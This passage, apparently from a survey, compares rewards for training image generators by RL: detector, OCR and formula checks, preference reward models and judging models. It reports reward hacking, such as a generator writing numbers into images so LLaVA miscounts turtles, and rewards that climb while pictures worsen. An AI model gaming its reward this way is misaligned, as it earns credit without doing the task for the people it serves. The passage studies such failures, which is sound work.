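The formula also has two weak points. On the usual Lab scale, pure red lies about 105 units from grey, while the threshold is only $\sqrt{10}$, or about 3.2 units, so a picture with seven barely visible tints could get the full reward. The paper defines hue as $\arctan(b/a)$, which gives opposite colours the same value. An orange-red pixel with $a = 50$ and $b = 30$ has the same ratio as a blue-green one with $a = -50$ and $b = -30$, so a picture split between those two colours would have an entropy of zero. The code may well use the two-argument arctangent, which would give them different values.

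### Comparing the prompt with a caption

In 2023, Black and colleagues also tried rewarding images for matching their prompts. They asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, what was happening in each one, and used the BERTScore recall between the prompt and LLaVA's answer as the reward. This score uses a language model to match each word of the prompt with the most similar word in the answer, then averages these similarities.

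The training prompts combined 45 animals with three activities: riding a bike, playing chess and washing dishes. After training, the pictures matched their prompts much better, including for new prompts such as "a duck taking an exam". The model also improved on training prompts where it had always failed before, such as "a dolphin riding a bike".

A caption can mention almost anything, so this reward is more flexible than a fixed list of checks, but it can credit only what the caption mentions. If LLaVA leaves out the bike's colour, the reward does little to train the model to draw a red bike for prompts that specify one. Recall averages only over the words in the prompt, so an unwanted elephant beside the dolphin lowers the reward little or not at all.

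Nearly all the pictures also became more like cartoons, although the reward did not specify that style. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator may have learned from data in which animals doing human activities are usually drawn, or that LLaVA may recognise simple cartoons more easily. If LLaVA is the cause, the generator was partly learning to draw pictures that are easy to caption.

A worse failure occurred when prompts asked for a specific number of animals. The image model learned to write the number into the picture. For a prompt asking for six turtles, one picture showed eight under the words "sixx ttutttas". The writing influenced LLaVA's count, so the image model could earn the reward without drawing the right number of animals. Black and colleagues knew of no general remedy. For their example pictures, they looked for the last version of each model before it began to deteriorate.

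### Object-detector checks

An object detector can count turtles by their boxes instead of relying on a description. Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GenEval*, built a benchmark on this idea. It has 553 short prompts for one object, two objects, a number of objects, a coloured object, two objects in a given position, or two objects in different colours. A program checks each picture as follows:

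1. A detector trained on COCO photographs finds the objects. The program keeps those with a confidence above 0.3, or above 0.9 for counting prompts, because the lower threshold let through too many false boxes.
2. For a number, the program compares the count with the prompt.
3. For a position, it compares the centres of the two boxes and requires a minimum distance between them.
4. For a colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and asks CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text, which colour name fits best.

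GenEval passes a picture only if it meets every requirement. To test this method, Ghosh and colleagues collected 6,000 annotations on 1,200 pictures. GenEval's verdicts matched the annotators' judgments 83% of the time, close to the 88% agreement between two annotators. On pictures where all the annotators agreed, the match rose to 91%.

Some of GenEval's failures follow from its rules. Later researchers pointed out that a correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail the position check, because the suitcase lies largely inside the table's bounding box. Other failures come from the networks it uses. Ghosh and colleagues found that holes in an object can confuse the colour check, that overlapping objects of one kind can merge into a single box, and that the detector is less accurate on clip art. The detector can also detect only COCO's 80 classes, which include cakes but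 not balloons or turtles. Because GenEval checks only what the prompt names, a smeared cake can pass if the detector still recognises it.

### GenEval as a reward

Flow-GRPO (Liu et al.) turns these checks into a reward with partial credit. If the prompt specifies $N$ objects and the detector finds $\hat N$, the count scores $1 - |\hat N - N|/N$. An image with five cups when the prompt specified four scores 0.75, and one with three cups when the prompt specified one scores −1. Correct colours and positions add to the reward.

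Zhang and Liu examined the released code and found that it averages the credits for each part of the prompt. When a prompt asks for two objects in a given position, each object drawn exactly once earns 1, and the right arrangement also earns 1. If both objects are drawn exactly once but the arrangement is wrong, the code records a 0 and an extra 1, so the reward is (1 + 1 + 0 + 1)/4, or 0.75. The table gives the share of images at each reward level for GenEval's 100 position prompts.

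| Picture | Reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both objects once, arranged as asked | 1 | 15.7% | 94.3% |
| Both objects once, arranged differently | 0.75 | 24.3% | 1.6% |
| One object missing or doubled | 0.33 | 38.3% | 3.6% |
| Two or more counting errors | 0 or less | 21.7% | 0.5% |

Partial credit can reinforce a wrong picture. If four pictures earn 1, 0.75, 0.33 and 0.33, their GRPO advantages are +1.39, +0.51, −0.95 and −0.95, so the wrongly arranged picture that earned 0.75 becomes more likely. With an all-or-nothing reward, its advantage would be −0.58. But partial credit, like graded credit for boxes, also lets the model learn from failed attempts. Zhang and Liu found 47 prompts that the starting model never solved in 32 attempts, and on 45 of them the attempts earned at least two different rewards. On the position prompts among them, the model could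 learn from those differences to draw both objects, but not where to put them.

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95. The position score rose from 0.24 to 0.99, while the colour score rose only from 0.81 to 0.92. The training prompts excluded the test prompts. In a separate run trained on 60 object classes, the score on 20 unseen classes rose from 0.64 to 0.90. A model trained to draw two to four objects improved its score for drawing five or six from 0.13 to 0.48. Later methods have scored slightly higher on GenEval, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists a best GenEval score of 0.97.

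The size of the gain depends on how strictly the scoring rule counts objects. GenEval's official rule accepts extra objects in most categories, whereas the reward is highest only when the counts are exact. When Zhang and Liu required exact counts, the same models scored 0.51 before training and 0.91 after, compared with 0.64 and 0.94 under the official rule. For prompts with two objects, the starting model scored 0.78 under the official rule and 0.50 under the strict one. The strict rule is probably closer to what a user wants when asking for one dog and one cat.

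All of these scores come from the detector that also supplied the training reward. Optimising for that reward can make images worse in ways the checks do not cover, especially without a KL penalty.

### GenEval's drift from human judgement

A detector whose results matched people's judgements in 2023 may not match them on newer pictures. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collected 23,226 judgements of pictures that eight generators made from GenEval's prompts. Three people judged whether each picture matched its prompt and answered a separate question about quality, so that they would not confuse the two. The table gives the percentage of correct pictures for six of the generators, from oldest to newest.

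| Generator | GenEval's verdict | People's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval's scores were within about 3 points of human scores on the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low on Gemini. It also ranked Gemini below Bagel and Qwen-Image, although people ranked Gemini first. Even the small gaps in the first two rows may hide mistakes, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pictures cancel out in an average.

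Kamath and colleagues attribute the drift to a change in what generators draw. COCO images usually show dining tables from above, with chairs or people around them. Bagel drew a dining table that the detector labelled a bench, so the picture failed. If the same detector were used as a reward, it would push a generator towards tables that look like COCO's, even if users liked other tables just as much.

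*EPIC* (2026) found a similar problem in pictures from its own system. GPT-5.5 judged that 190 of the 227 pictures GenEval had rejected (84%) met the prompt. This audit used one model to check another's judgments, and it covered only rejected pictures, so it could not find any that GenEval had wrongly accepted.

When an assistant first expanded the prompts with extra detail, people judged 96.7% of Gemini's pictures correct, while GenEval gave it only 82.1%. Flow-GRPO's GenEval score of 0.95 is higher than Gemini's, but that doesn't show that people would judge more of its pictures correct. The newer benchmark, GenEval 2, combines up to ten requirements in one prompt and scores pictures with a checklist that a judging model answers. On this benchmark, *EvoGen-Harness* (2026) reports 0.22 for Flow-GRPO, 0.35 for Qwen-Image and 0.45 for Nano Banana, another name for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. Because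 these are different generators, the comparison cannot isolate the effect of training on GenEval, but it shows that a generator with a near-perfect GenEval score can still score low on harder prompts. GenEval 2 scores can also be wrong. In the tests by Kamath and colleagues, GenEval 2 gave Gemini 44.6%, while people judged only 31.0% of Gemini's pictures fully correct.

### Text recognition

If the birthday card should carry a greeting, a program can read the picture with optical character recognition (OCR) and compare the result with the requested words. Liu and colleagues use the reward

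$$r = \max\left(1 - \frac{N_e}{N_{\text{ref}}},\; 0\right)$$

where $N_{\text{ref}}$ is the number of characters requested and $N_e$ is the edit distance, the smallest number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to correct the text. "HAPPY BIRTDAY" needs one insertion to become the 14-character "HAPPY BIRTHDAY", so it earns 1 − 1/14, or 0.93. The formula also limits unwanted text. A sign that should say "SALE" but says "SALE SALE" has five surplus characters, including the space, so it earns nothing.

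Training on this reward raised average text accuracy from 0.59 to 0.92, and *A Survey of Flow Matching in Reinforcement Learning* lists 0.95 for a later method. But a misspelled card is useless to most people, even if it is nearly right. When Zhang and Liu counted only strings that the program read back exactly as requested, the trained model succeeded in 64% of pictures, up from 19%. For strings of 17 characters or more, the success rate rose from 10% to 51%. A designer who cares about exact spelling could keep the partial credit and add a bonus for a perfect string.

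*VAR RL Done Right* (2026) uses a fuller reward that adds a completeness score to a similarity score and subtracts a penalty. The completeness score accounts for the OCR program's confidence in each word. The program lowercases the requested words first, so the reward cannot enforce capitals.

OCR rewards can miss malformed letters. If an "R" has an extra leg, the OCR program may still read it as an "R", and the picture's score does not drop. *TextPecker* (2026) identifies this weakness in both OCR rewards and OCR benchmarks. It adds a check for malformed letters and reports clearly better results than training on OCR alone. *Blame Errant Words, Not the Canvas* (2026) points out that one score for the whole picture hides differences between its pieces of text. If a poster has two perfect lines and one garbled line, all three get the same credit, so its system scores each line separately.

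An OCR reward scores only the text in an image. In a human evaluation reported in *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025), training on an OCR reward improved how well the text matched the prompt but made the pictures less attractive.

### Readable rules and unreadable detectors

Ghosh and colleagues argue that detector checks are easier to interpret than a single similarity score because they show which requirement failed. If a card fails, its designer can find out whether the count, the colour or the position was wrong. Other researchers can also repeat the calculation if they use the same version of each network. Kamath and colleagues recommend openly available judges because a company can change or withdraw a closed one.

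A written rule is also relatively easy to repair. Ghosh and colleagues raised the confidence threshold when their detector counted too many objects, and they designed GenEval so that others could replace the detector or the colour classifier separately. Zhang and Liu could identify the odd 0.75 by reading the code. A designer could likewise see the weak points in the colourfulness formula by reading it, and correct them in a line or two.

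However, reading the rule does not explain the detector's classifications. When Zhang and Liu asked for "a purple bear", the starting model drew a purple toy every time, and the detector classified each one as a teddy bear. GenEval treats bears and teddy bears as separate classes, so every picture failed. When they rescored the pictures as teddy bears, all passed. A designer reading the rule "find one bear and check that it is purple" would see nothing wrong with it and could not tell that toys do not count, because the boundary between the two classes lies in the detector's millions of learned parameters.

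Replacing the detector would make old and new scores hard to compare, and the replacement could also drift. Kamath and colleagues found that judging models asked a single question about the whole picture agreed less with people when the generator was newer than the judging model. Training can cause a similar shift much sooner, because the generator's pictures change as it learns. A designer therefore needs to compare the program's results with people's judgments of new pictures throughout training, including pictures that the program passed.

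## Reward models learned from human comparisons

A designer can train a network to predict people's judgements instead of writing a rule and checking it against them. People look at two pictures made from the same prompt and choose one. The network learns to give the chosen picture a higher score, and RL then uses that score as the reward.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Many of these networks rely on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each picture $x$ for prompt $c$ a score $r(x, c)$ and assumes that the chance of people choosing picture A over picture B depends only on the difference between their scores:

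$$P(A \succ B \mid c) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Solving for the difference gives $r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$, the logarithm of the odds.

Suppose 75 of 100 voters prefer birthday card A to card B, and 80 of 100 prefer B to card C. The odds are 3 to 1 and 4 to 1, so A's score is ln 3, or about 1.1, above B's, and B's is ln 4, or about 1.4, above C's. If C has a score of 0, then B has 1.4 and A has 2.5. The formula also predicts that A would beat C with odds of 3 × 4 = 12 to 1, or 92% of the time, even though nobody has voted on that pair.

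Only the differences between scores matter, so scores of 100, 101.4 and 102.5 would predict the same votes as 0, 1.4 and 2.5. This applies to each prompt separately, because voters compare only pictures made from the same prompt. A network that added 5 to the score of every birthday card and nothing to any landscape would fit the votes equally well. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* (2026) reports that the range of ImageReward-style scores varies between datasets, which makes it unreliable to compare the raw scores with human ratings. GRPO avoids the problem because it subtracts the average score of a group of pictures made from the same prompt.

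### Fitting a network to votes

If $x_w$ is the picture a voter chose and $x_l$ the one they rejected, training minimises the average of

$$-\ln \sigma\big(r(x_w, c) - r(x_l, c)\big)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on the theory of deep learning, describes fitting a reward model to human comparisons as logistic regression on reward differences. Suppose the network scores the chosen picture 0.5 below the rejected one. It gives the human's choice a probability of 38%, and the loss is 0.97. If the chosen picture scores 3 above the rejected one, the loss is 0.05. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the score difference is one minus the predicted probability, so it is about 13 times as large for the wrongly ordered pair.

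When many people vote on the same pair of images, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability that an image wins equals its share of the votes. Disagreement among voters therefore keeps the gap between the two images' rewards small. A gap of zero can mean that nobody sees a difference between the images, or that half the voters strongly prefer one and half strongly prefer the other.

A single score per picture also cannot represent cyclic preferences. If most voters preferred A to B for its spelling, B to C for its colours and C to A for its layout, no three scores could reproduce those results. *From Approximation to Emergence* therefore treats the formula as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

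The score also lets one quality make up for another. Suppose the right number of balloons adds 0.5 to a card's score, and attractive lighting adds 1. A well-lit card with four balloons instead of three then scores 0.5 higher than a correct card with dull lighting, and the network predicts it will win 62% of votes. That prediction may be accurate, but the user who needs three balloons would get a worse card.

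### From ImageReward to RewardDance

The first widely used preference reward models for images, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, appeared in 2023 and adapted CLIP or the similar BLIP, both fairly small networks. Newer models start from vision-language models, which are language models that also take images as input. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) gives the sizes of the first four datasets in the table.

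| Reward model | Year | Starting network | Compared pairs in its dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 2023 | BLIP | 137,000 |
| PickScore | 2023 | CLIP | 584,000 |
| HPSv2 | 2023 | CLIP | 798,000 |
| HPSv3 | 2025 | Qwen2-VL-7B | 1.17 million |
| Arena reward model | 2026 | Qwen3.6-27B | about 5 million |

The starting network strongly affects how accurately a reward model predicts human votes. When Ma and colleagues trained different networks under the same conditions, CLIP correctly predicted 63.5% of the test votes in their dataset, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen2-VL 66.3%, and the 7-billion-parameter version 76.9%.

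HPSv3 also accounts for unreliable votes. It represents each picture's score as a normal distribution instead of a single number, and averages the Bradley-Terry probability over both pictures' distributions. If one picture's mean score is 2 higher and both standard deviations are 1, its predicted chance of winning is about 82%, compared with 88% if the scores were fixed at their means. This change raised accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on PickScore's test votes but by only 0.6 on HPSv3's own.

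UnifiedReward (2025) uses one vision-language model to score generated pictures and videos as well as answers to questions about pictures. Most earlier reward models added an output layer that produced a number. *RewardDance* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the model two pictures, a prompt, a list of criteria and the question of whether the second picture is better. The reward is the probability that the model gives to the word "yes". During RL, one picture comes from the generator in training and the other is a reference, chosen in advance as the best of several attempts at the same prompt.

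Wu and colleagues argue that this format suits a vision-language model better, because such a model already works by predicting the next word. They trained versions with 1 billion to 26 billion parameters and report that the larger ones led to better pictures and were harder to exploit.

### The Arena reward model and the value of more votes

Arena runs a public website where people compare pictures from two unnamed generators. For *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from the site, cast between April 2025 and June 2026 on pictures from more than 100 generators. They removed careless voters and poor prompts, added one output layer to Qwen3.6-27B, and trained for one pass over the votes. During training, they slightly altered the pictures' colours and added noise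 so that the score would depend less on such details.

To measure the value of more votes, they saved the reward model at several points and used each version to train the same generator, FLUX.2-dev. A judging model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, then compared each trained generator's pictures with those from the original on 1,000 prompts.

| Votes used by the reward model | Win rate of the trained generator |
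|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.537 |
| 100,000 | 0.607 |
| 500,000 | 0.611 |
| Full set | 0.642 |

Going from 10,000 to 100,000 votes added 0.070, while going from 100,000 to 500,000 added only 0.004. The 95% confidence interval for the result at 500,000 votes runs from 0.617 to 0.666, so the 0.004 gain could easily be due to chance. Ban and colleagues also ran each experiment only once.

The number of updates changed along with the number of votes. The reward model processed about 1,000 pairs per update, so the 10,000-vote version had received only about ten updates. A developer with 10,000 votes could train on them several times and might do better than 0.537. All four runs also included rewards for following the prompt, which contributed to every win rate.

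The ranking of reward models also depends on the judge. With the same training recipe, Gemini preferred the results of the Arena reward model (0.642) to those of PickScore (0.581), while GPT-5.4 preferred those of PickScore (0.611 versus 0.561). PickScore had learned from about a ninth as many votes as the Arena model, so more votes helped according to only one judge. The experiment does not show how much they would help according to people.

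### Testing agreement with people

The usual test of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out votes, the share of new pairs in which it gives the higher score to the picture people chose. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Accuracy depends heavily on where the pairs come from. HPSv2 predicts 83.3% of the test votes in its own dataset but only 65.3% of those in HPSv3's.

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025), usually called MMRB2, is a harder test. Its text-to-image part has 1,000 pairs of pictures from recent generators. Nine judging models compared each candidate pair in both orders, and the researchers discarded pairs on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. Three professional annotators then rated the remaining pairs, and the researchers removed those on which the annotators strongly disagreed or had no clear preference.

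Annotators agreed with one another on 95.3% of the remaining pairs. Hu and colleagues had filtered the pairs to keep those that were clear to people but not to models, so on randomly chosen pairs, people would probably agree less often and models would probably score higher.

The first four scores in the next table come from Hu and colleagues, and the next four come from *RubricRM* (Kan, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The last comes from *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which gives a judging model written criteria for each prompt.

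| Model | Accuracy on MMRB2 text-to-image pairs |
|---|---|
| ImageReward | 54.0% |
| HPSv2 | 54.7% |
| PickScore | 58.6% |
| HPSv3 | 60.2% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-8B | 69.2% |
| RubricRM-Gen-9B | 72.0% |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with written criteria | 78.9% |

The reward models from 2023 do little better than guessing. Hu and colleagues suggest that these models were trained on images from older generators and are less accurate on images from newer ones, as GenEval's detector was. HPSv3 shows a similar drop. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* reports that HPSv3 predicts 76.9% of the test votes in its own dataset, about the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro (76.6%), but only 60.2% on MMRB2, where Gemini reaches 75.1%.

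Unfamiliar subjects can cause an even larger drop. *Anthropogenic Regional Adaptation in Multimodal Vision-Language Model* tested four reward models on 500 pairs from SEA-VL, a collection of images from Southeast Asia. The best model's scores matched the human ranking in only 46.6% of pairs.

For RL, the most relevant pairs are those in which one generator made both pictures, because GRPO compares a generator's outputs only with one another. These pairs are also harder to judge. Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people on 79.7% of the MMRB2 pairs from two different generators but on 70.4% of the pairs from a single one. For Qwen3-VL-32B, an open model that a developer could more easily run during training, agreement fell from 71.0% to 59.1%. HPSv3's ranking of 11 generators had a correlation of 0.94 with people's ranking, but this is weak evidence that it can pick the better of two pictures from the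 same generator.

*Omni-Reward* (2025) gives a criterion for each pair of outputs and has a version that allows ties. The better output can depend on whether the criterion is "more realistic" or "closer to the prompt", so the test can show which of these a model can judge.

### Why agreement does not make a score safe to optimise

Hu and colleagues also checked whether a judging model's accuracy on MMRB2 predicts its usefulness. Seven judging models each picked the best of eight outputs, and the benchmark scores of the chosen outputs correlated with the judges' MMRB2 accuracy at above 0.8. With GPT-5 as the judge, the generator FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench rose from 73% to 79%.

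Picking the best of eight chooses among pictures that the generator already makes fairly often, whereas RL can make a rare kind of picture common. Suppose one picture in 1,000 has a decorative border of meaningless letters, and the reward model wrongly gives such pictures 2 extra points. In a test of 1,000 pairs, about two of the 2,000 pictures would have the border. Even if the reward model got both pairs wrong, its accuracy would fall by only 0.2 percentage points.

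If a reward model gives 2 extra points for a border, and pictures with and without one otherwise score the same, ideal training with a KL penalty of strength $\beta = 0.2$ would multiply the odds of a border by $e^{2/0.2} = e^{10}$, or about 22,000. A border that started in about 0.1% of pictures would then appear in about 96%. A reward model with 95% accuracy could have this flaw, while one with 70% accuracy and mostly random errors might be safer to train on.

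When Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a preference reward alone, the reward kept rising while the pictures got worse. A more informative test of a reward model would therefore include pictures from a generator already trained against it.

### Missing one wrong part

If a user asks for three balloons, the reward should be lower for an image with four. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang et al., 2026) tests whether reward models catch such errors by keeping the image fixed and changing the prompt. The model must give a higher score to the correct prompt than to one with, for example, a wrong number or position. The paper also tests Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general vision-language model, by asking it whether the image is a good depiction of the prompt and using the probability of "yes" as the score.

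| Model | Number (CV-Count) | Position (WhatsUp) | Arrangement (Winoground) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 55.6% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| PickScore | 52.8% | 50.6% | 54.6% |
| HPSv2 | 56.2% | 50.0% | 54.2% |
| HPSv3 | 62.7% | 85.9% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.5% | 97.0% | 83.4% |

The three oldest models score close to chance on all three tests, although they did much better at spotting objects that the description had wrongly added. HPSv3 scores below the general model, which suggests that learning from votes damaged skills its starting network had. Part of the gap may instead reflect a different starting network, because Su, Wang and colleagues treat Qwen2.5-VL-7B as the starting point for HPSv3, while Ma and colleagues name the older Qwen2-VL-7B. However, Su, Wang and colleagues saw the same loss when they trained a small Qwen3 model on ImageReward's data. Changing fewer of the model's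 parameters, or averaging the trained model with the original, did not prevent the loss.

The test also requires scores to be comparable across prompts, which a network can't learn from ordinary votes. Voters compare pictures for one prompt, so adding a different constant to the scores for each prompt doesn't change the rankings. A network that ranked every set of pictures perfectly could still give the wrong prompt a higher score when two prompts are compared for one picture.

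Su, Wang and colleagues therefore added training pairs that contain one picture with a correct and an incorrect description. These pairs train the model to compare scores across prompts, and it can't rely on how attractive the picture is because both descriptions share it. The resulting reward model predicted votes as well as or better than existing ones. Generators trained with it also scored an average of 5.5% higher on GenEval than generators trained with the other reward models.

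### Judging models

A judging model is a general vision-language model that a designer prompts to evaluate an output. Its reward is partly hand-written and partly learned, because the designer writes the prompt but the model's training determines its response.

How a model is asked to compare images affects how reliable its answer is. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-VL-8B groups of eight images in one message and asked it to pick the best. Reordering the images changed the winner in 62.5% of groups. Adding an image that the model rated below the top two could also switch its choice from one of those two to the other.

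Showing the judge two pictures at a time, in both orders, and adding up its log-odds for each picture gave better results. Suppose the judge slightly favours picture A, by 0.3, but also favours whichever picture comes first, by 0.6. Its log-odds for A are 0.9 when A comes first and −0.3 when A comes second. B would win if only the second order were used, but adding the two log-odds cancels the advantage of coming first and leaves 0.6, so A wins.

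Chang and colleagues had the same judging model use three methods to pick the best of nine pictures that people had rated. Comparing pairs in both orders recovered 38.0% of the largest possible gain over a random pick, rating each picture alone recovered 31.0%, and showing all the pictures at once recovered 27.6%. A designer who reports only the judging model therefore leaves out an important part of the reward, the method the model used to judge the pictures.

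Judging models also agree with people more on narrow questions than on broad ones. In *PixelBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra gave pixel-art pictures an overall score from 0 to 100, and its rank agreement with people was 0.53, which means that about 76% of pairs came out in the same order, ignoring ties. In *KnowVis* (2026), judging models answered explicit yes/no questions about pictures and matched people's answers 91% to 98% of the time, depending on the judge and the test. The lower figures come with a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.71 to 0.75, which implies that chance alone would produce agreement on roughly 70% of questions.

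### Learned scores for boxes and masks

Detection and segmentation also have learned quality scores, but the ones closest to a reward are trained on annotations instead of human comparisons. Examples are the box confidences in Pinto and colleagues' detector, the metric predictor in *MetricOpt*, and SAM 2's predictions of the IoU of its masks. These scores leave out anything that the metric they predict doesn't measure. Even a perfect predictor of IoU, for example, would not account for the human preference for larger boxes that Strafforello and colleagues found.

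The answers in that study were comparisons, so a designer could fit a Bradley-Terry model to similar data. If 80% of voters chose the larger box, the model would score it 1.4 higher than the smaller one. Such a reward could also score boxes on photographs that nobody has annotated. But the aquarium study found that people's trust in boxes did not match how well they performed when using them, so a reward learned from votes might favor tidy-looking boxes over useful ones. It is unclear how many developers train detectors or segmenters on human votes. Visual-RFT, TARS, VLM-R1 and PointRL all compute their rewards from annotations.

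### Hand-written and learned rewards compared

| | Hand-written reward | Preference reward model | Judging model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | What the rule names | Whatever influenced the voters | What the question asks about |
| One wrong part | Clear drop, if the program detects it | Often little or no drop | Clear drop on explicit questions, less reliable on counting |
| Cost of scoring | A calculation, sometimes with a detector | One pass through a network | One or many calls to a large model |
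| Audit and repair | Read and edit the rule | Probe with tests and retrain | Edit the question, but test the answers |
| Annotation | True boxes or masks; usually none for pictures | Thousands to millions of votes | Few or none to start, some to check it |

Preference reward models cover the most aspects of an image, because a voter can react to anything in it. Ban and colleagues trained FLUX.2-dev on a single reward at a time. When the reward was a checklist of the requested content, answered by a judging model, the trained generator won about 37% of comparisons with the original according to both Gemini and GPT-5.4. When the reward was the Arena reward model, it won 51% according to Gemini and 42% according to GPT-5.4. The Arena reward did less harm, but neither reward gave a clear improvement. Votes cover only what people notice at a glance, so they would be a poor guide to whether a drawing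 helps someone assemble a shelf.

A hand-written check is the most direct way to penalize an image for one wrong part. The GenEval-based reward falls by a known amount if the image has one cake too many, however attractive it is, but this reward cannot count balloons. A judging model can be prompted to count balloons, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B picked the right number in only 70.5% of the CV-Count pairs.

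A preference reward model is expensive to build. Ma and colleagues had between 9 and 19 people compare each newly annotated pair, and trained HPSv3 on 48 data-centre GPUs. Hu and colleagues paid annotators $85 an hour and collected about 17,700 judgements to get 3,000 usable pairs across three tasks. At one minute per judgement, that would cost about $25,000, or $8 per usable pair. Arena gets its votes from people who use its website, but few developers have that option.

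A trained preference reward model scores each picture in one pass, while a judging model can need many. Ban and colleagues drew 24 pictures per prompt. Comparing every pair in both orders would take 24 × 23 = 552 calls per prompt, while rating each picture alone would take 24. A designer who wants the more reliable pairwise method may therefore have to use smaller groups or a smaller judge.

A preference reward model is the hardest of the three to audit because it returns a score without a reason. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) warns that a generator may raise this score by changing brightness or saturation while ignoring the prompt. The designer can find such a flaw only by testing for it, and usually has to collect new data and retrain to remove it, as Su, Wang and colleagues did.

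Written criteria make a verdict easier to inspect. RubricRM lists criteria for each prompt, gives each a weight, and scores both pictures on each from 0 to 4. Suppose the number of balloons has a weight of 0.5, the layout 0.3 and visual quality 0.2. A correct but dull card with scores of 4, 4 and 1 gets a total of 3.4, while a prettier card with the wrong number of balloons and scores of 1, 4 and 4 gets 2.5. A designer can see why the first card won and could change the weights.

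The reasons RubricRM states for a decision may still not be the real ones, because it learned from examples in which Gemini 3.1 Pro was told which picture people had chosen and wrote criteria to fit. Kan and colleagues caution that the criteria and scores are not guaranteed to explain what caused a decision.

Which reward needs more annotation depends on the task. In detection and segmentation, overlap rewards need a ground-truth box or mask for every training image, whereas a preference reward model could score new images without one. In image generation, GenEval-style checks need no human comparisons, while a preference reward model needs many. These comparisons also become outdated as generators improve, so developers who rely on them have to keep collecting more. HPSv2 learned from almost 800,000 comparisons, yet its accuracy on MMRB2's newer images is less than five percentage points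 above chance.

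## Whose preferences a learned reward represents

Collecting new votes keeps a reward model up to date, but it does not determine whose preferences the model represents. A preference reward model's single score combines what the average rater likes, what the user who wrote the prompt wants, and how well made the image is, regardless of taste.

Suppose a user wants a card that looks like an old phone snapshot and asks for a dim, blurry photograph of a cake. The generator returns three images: one sharp and bright, one dim and blurry, and one dim and blurry with a fork that melts into the plate. Most raters would probably prefer the first, but this user wants the second. A check only for faults like the melted fork would give the first two the same score.

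A designer can ask voters separately about bias, image quality and match with the prompt. *BAFIS* (2026) did so on a public website, and its ranking of generators depended on which question voters answered. For HPSv3, Ma and colleagues instead asked annotators to make one overall choice, considering detail, artistry and aesthetics and not only how well the image matched the prompt.

### How an average treats a minority

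When raters disagree, training can make a generator produce the majority's preferred style almost every time, even if the majority is small. Suppose 60% of raters prefer bright cards and 40% prefer muted ones. The Bradley-Terry model then scores bright cards ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above muted ones. If the generator starts by drawing each style half the time, ideal training with a KL penalty of strength 0.1 multiplies the odds of a bright card by $1.5^{10}$, or about 58, so the generator ends up drawing bright cards 98% of the time.

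Averaging preferences can also produce a compromise that nobody wants. *the rise of opinionated models* (2025) quotes the developers of the generator FLUX.1 Krea, who argue that merging two groups' tastes gives a distribution "not biased enough to make either party happy". They trained their generator towards their own team's taste, and Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.1 Krea [dev]* presents the result as an "opinionated" model, which makes the choice of taste explicit.

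### The argument against one aesthetic standard

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the ICML conference, object to training generators on a single standard of beauty. Their argument has four steps:

1. Reward models encode the average taste of their raters.
2. Some users deliberately ask for pictures that go against that taste.
3. Training a generator on the average then overrides what those users asked for.
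4. An image generator is a tool, and a tool should follow its user.

Guo and colleagues accept that an average taste exists as a statistical fact, and they don't consider the reward models faulty, since the models work as their developers intended. They support the second step with examples from art and satire. Dada artists used deliberate ugliness to confront the horror of the First World War, and photographers blur pictures to convey motion. The fourth step is a value judgement. It does not extend to unsafe content, and it allows a generator to follow popular taste until the user asks for something else. Experiments can test the first and third steps.

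### Testing rewards on requests for disliked traits

Guo and colleagues had a language model rewrite 300 captions of COCO photographs so that each requested two to four traits that raters usually mark down, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a negative mood. Image generators then produced one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten caption. Each reward model scored both pictures against the rewritten caption, and was counted correct if it gave the higher score to the picture that a large vision-language model had labelled as the better fit. An earlier check had shown strong agreement between the vision-language model and people (a weighted kappa of 0.80).

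| Scorer | Learned from image votes | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-L | No | 96.5% | 0.89 |
| CLIP-L | No | 91.3% | 0.81 |
| PickScore | Yes | 85.1% | 0.71 |
| HPS | Yes | 83.5% | 0.65 |
| ImageReward | Yes | 76.2% | 0.71 |
| MPS | Yes | 70.6% | 0.58 |
| HPSv2.1 | Yes | 56.5% | 0.53 |
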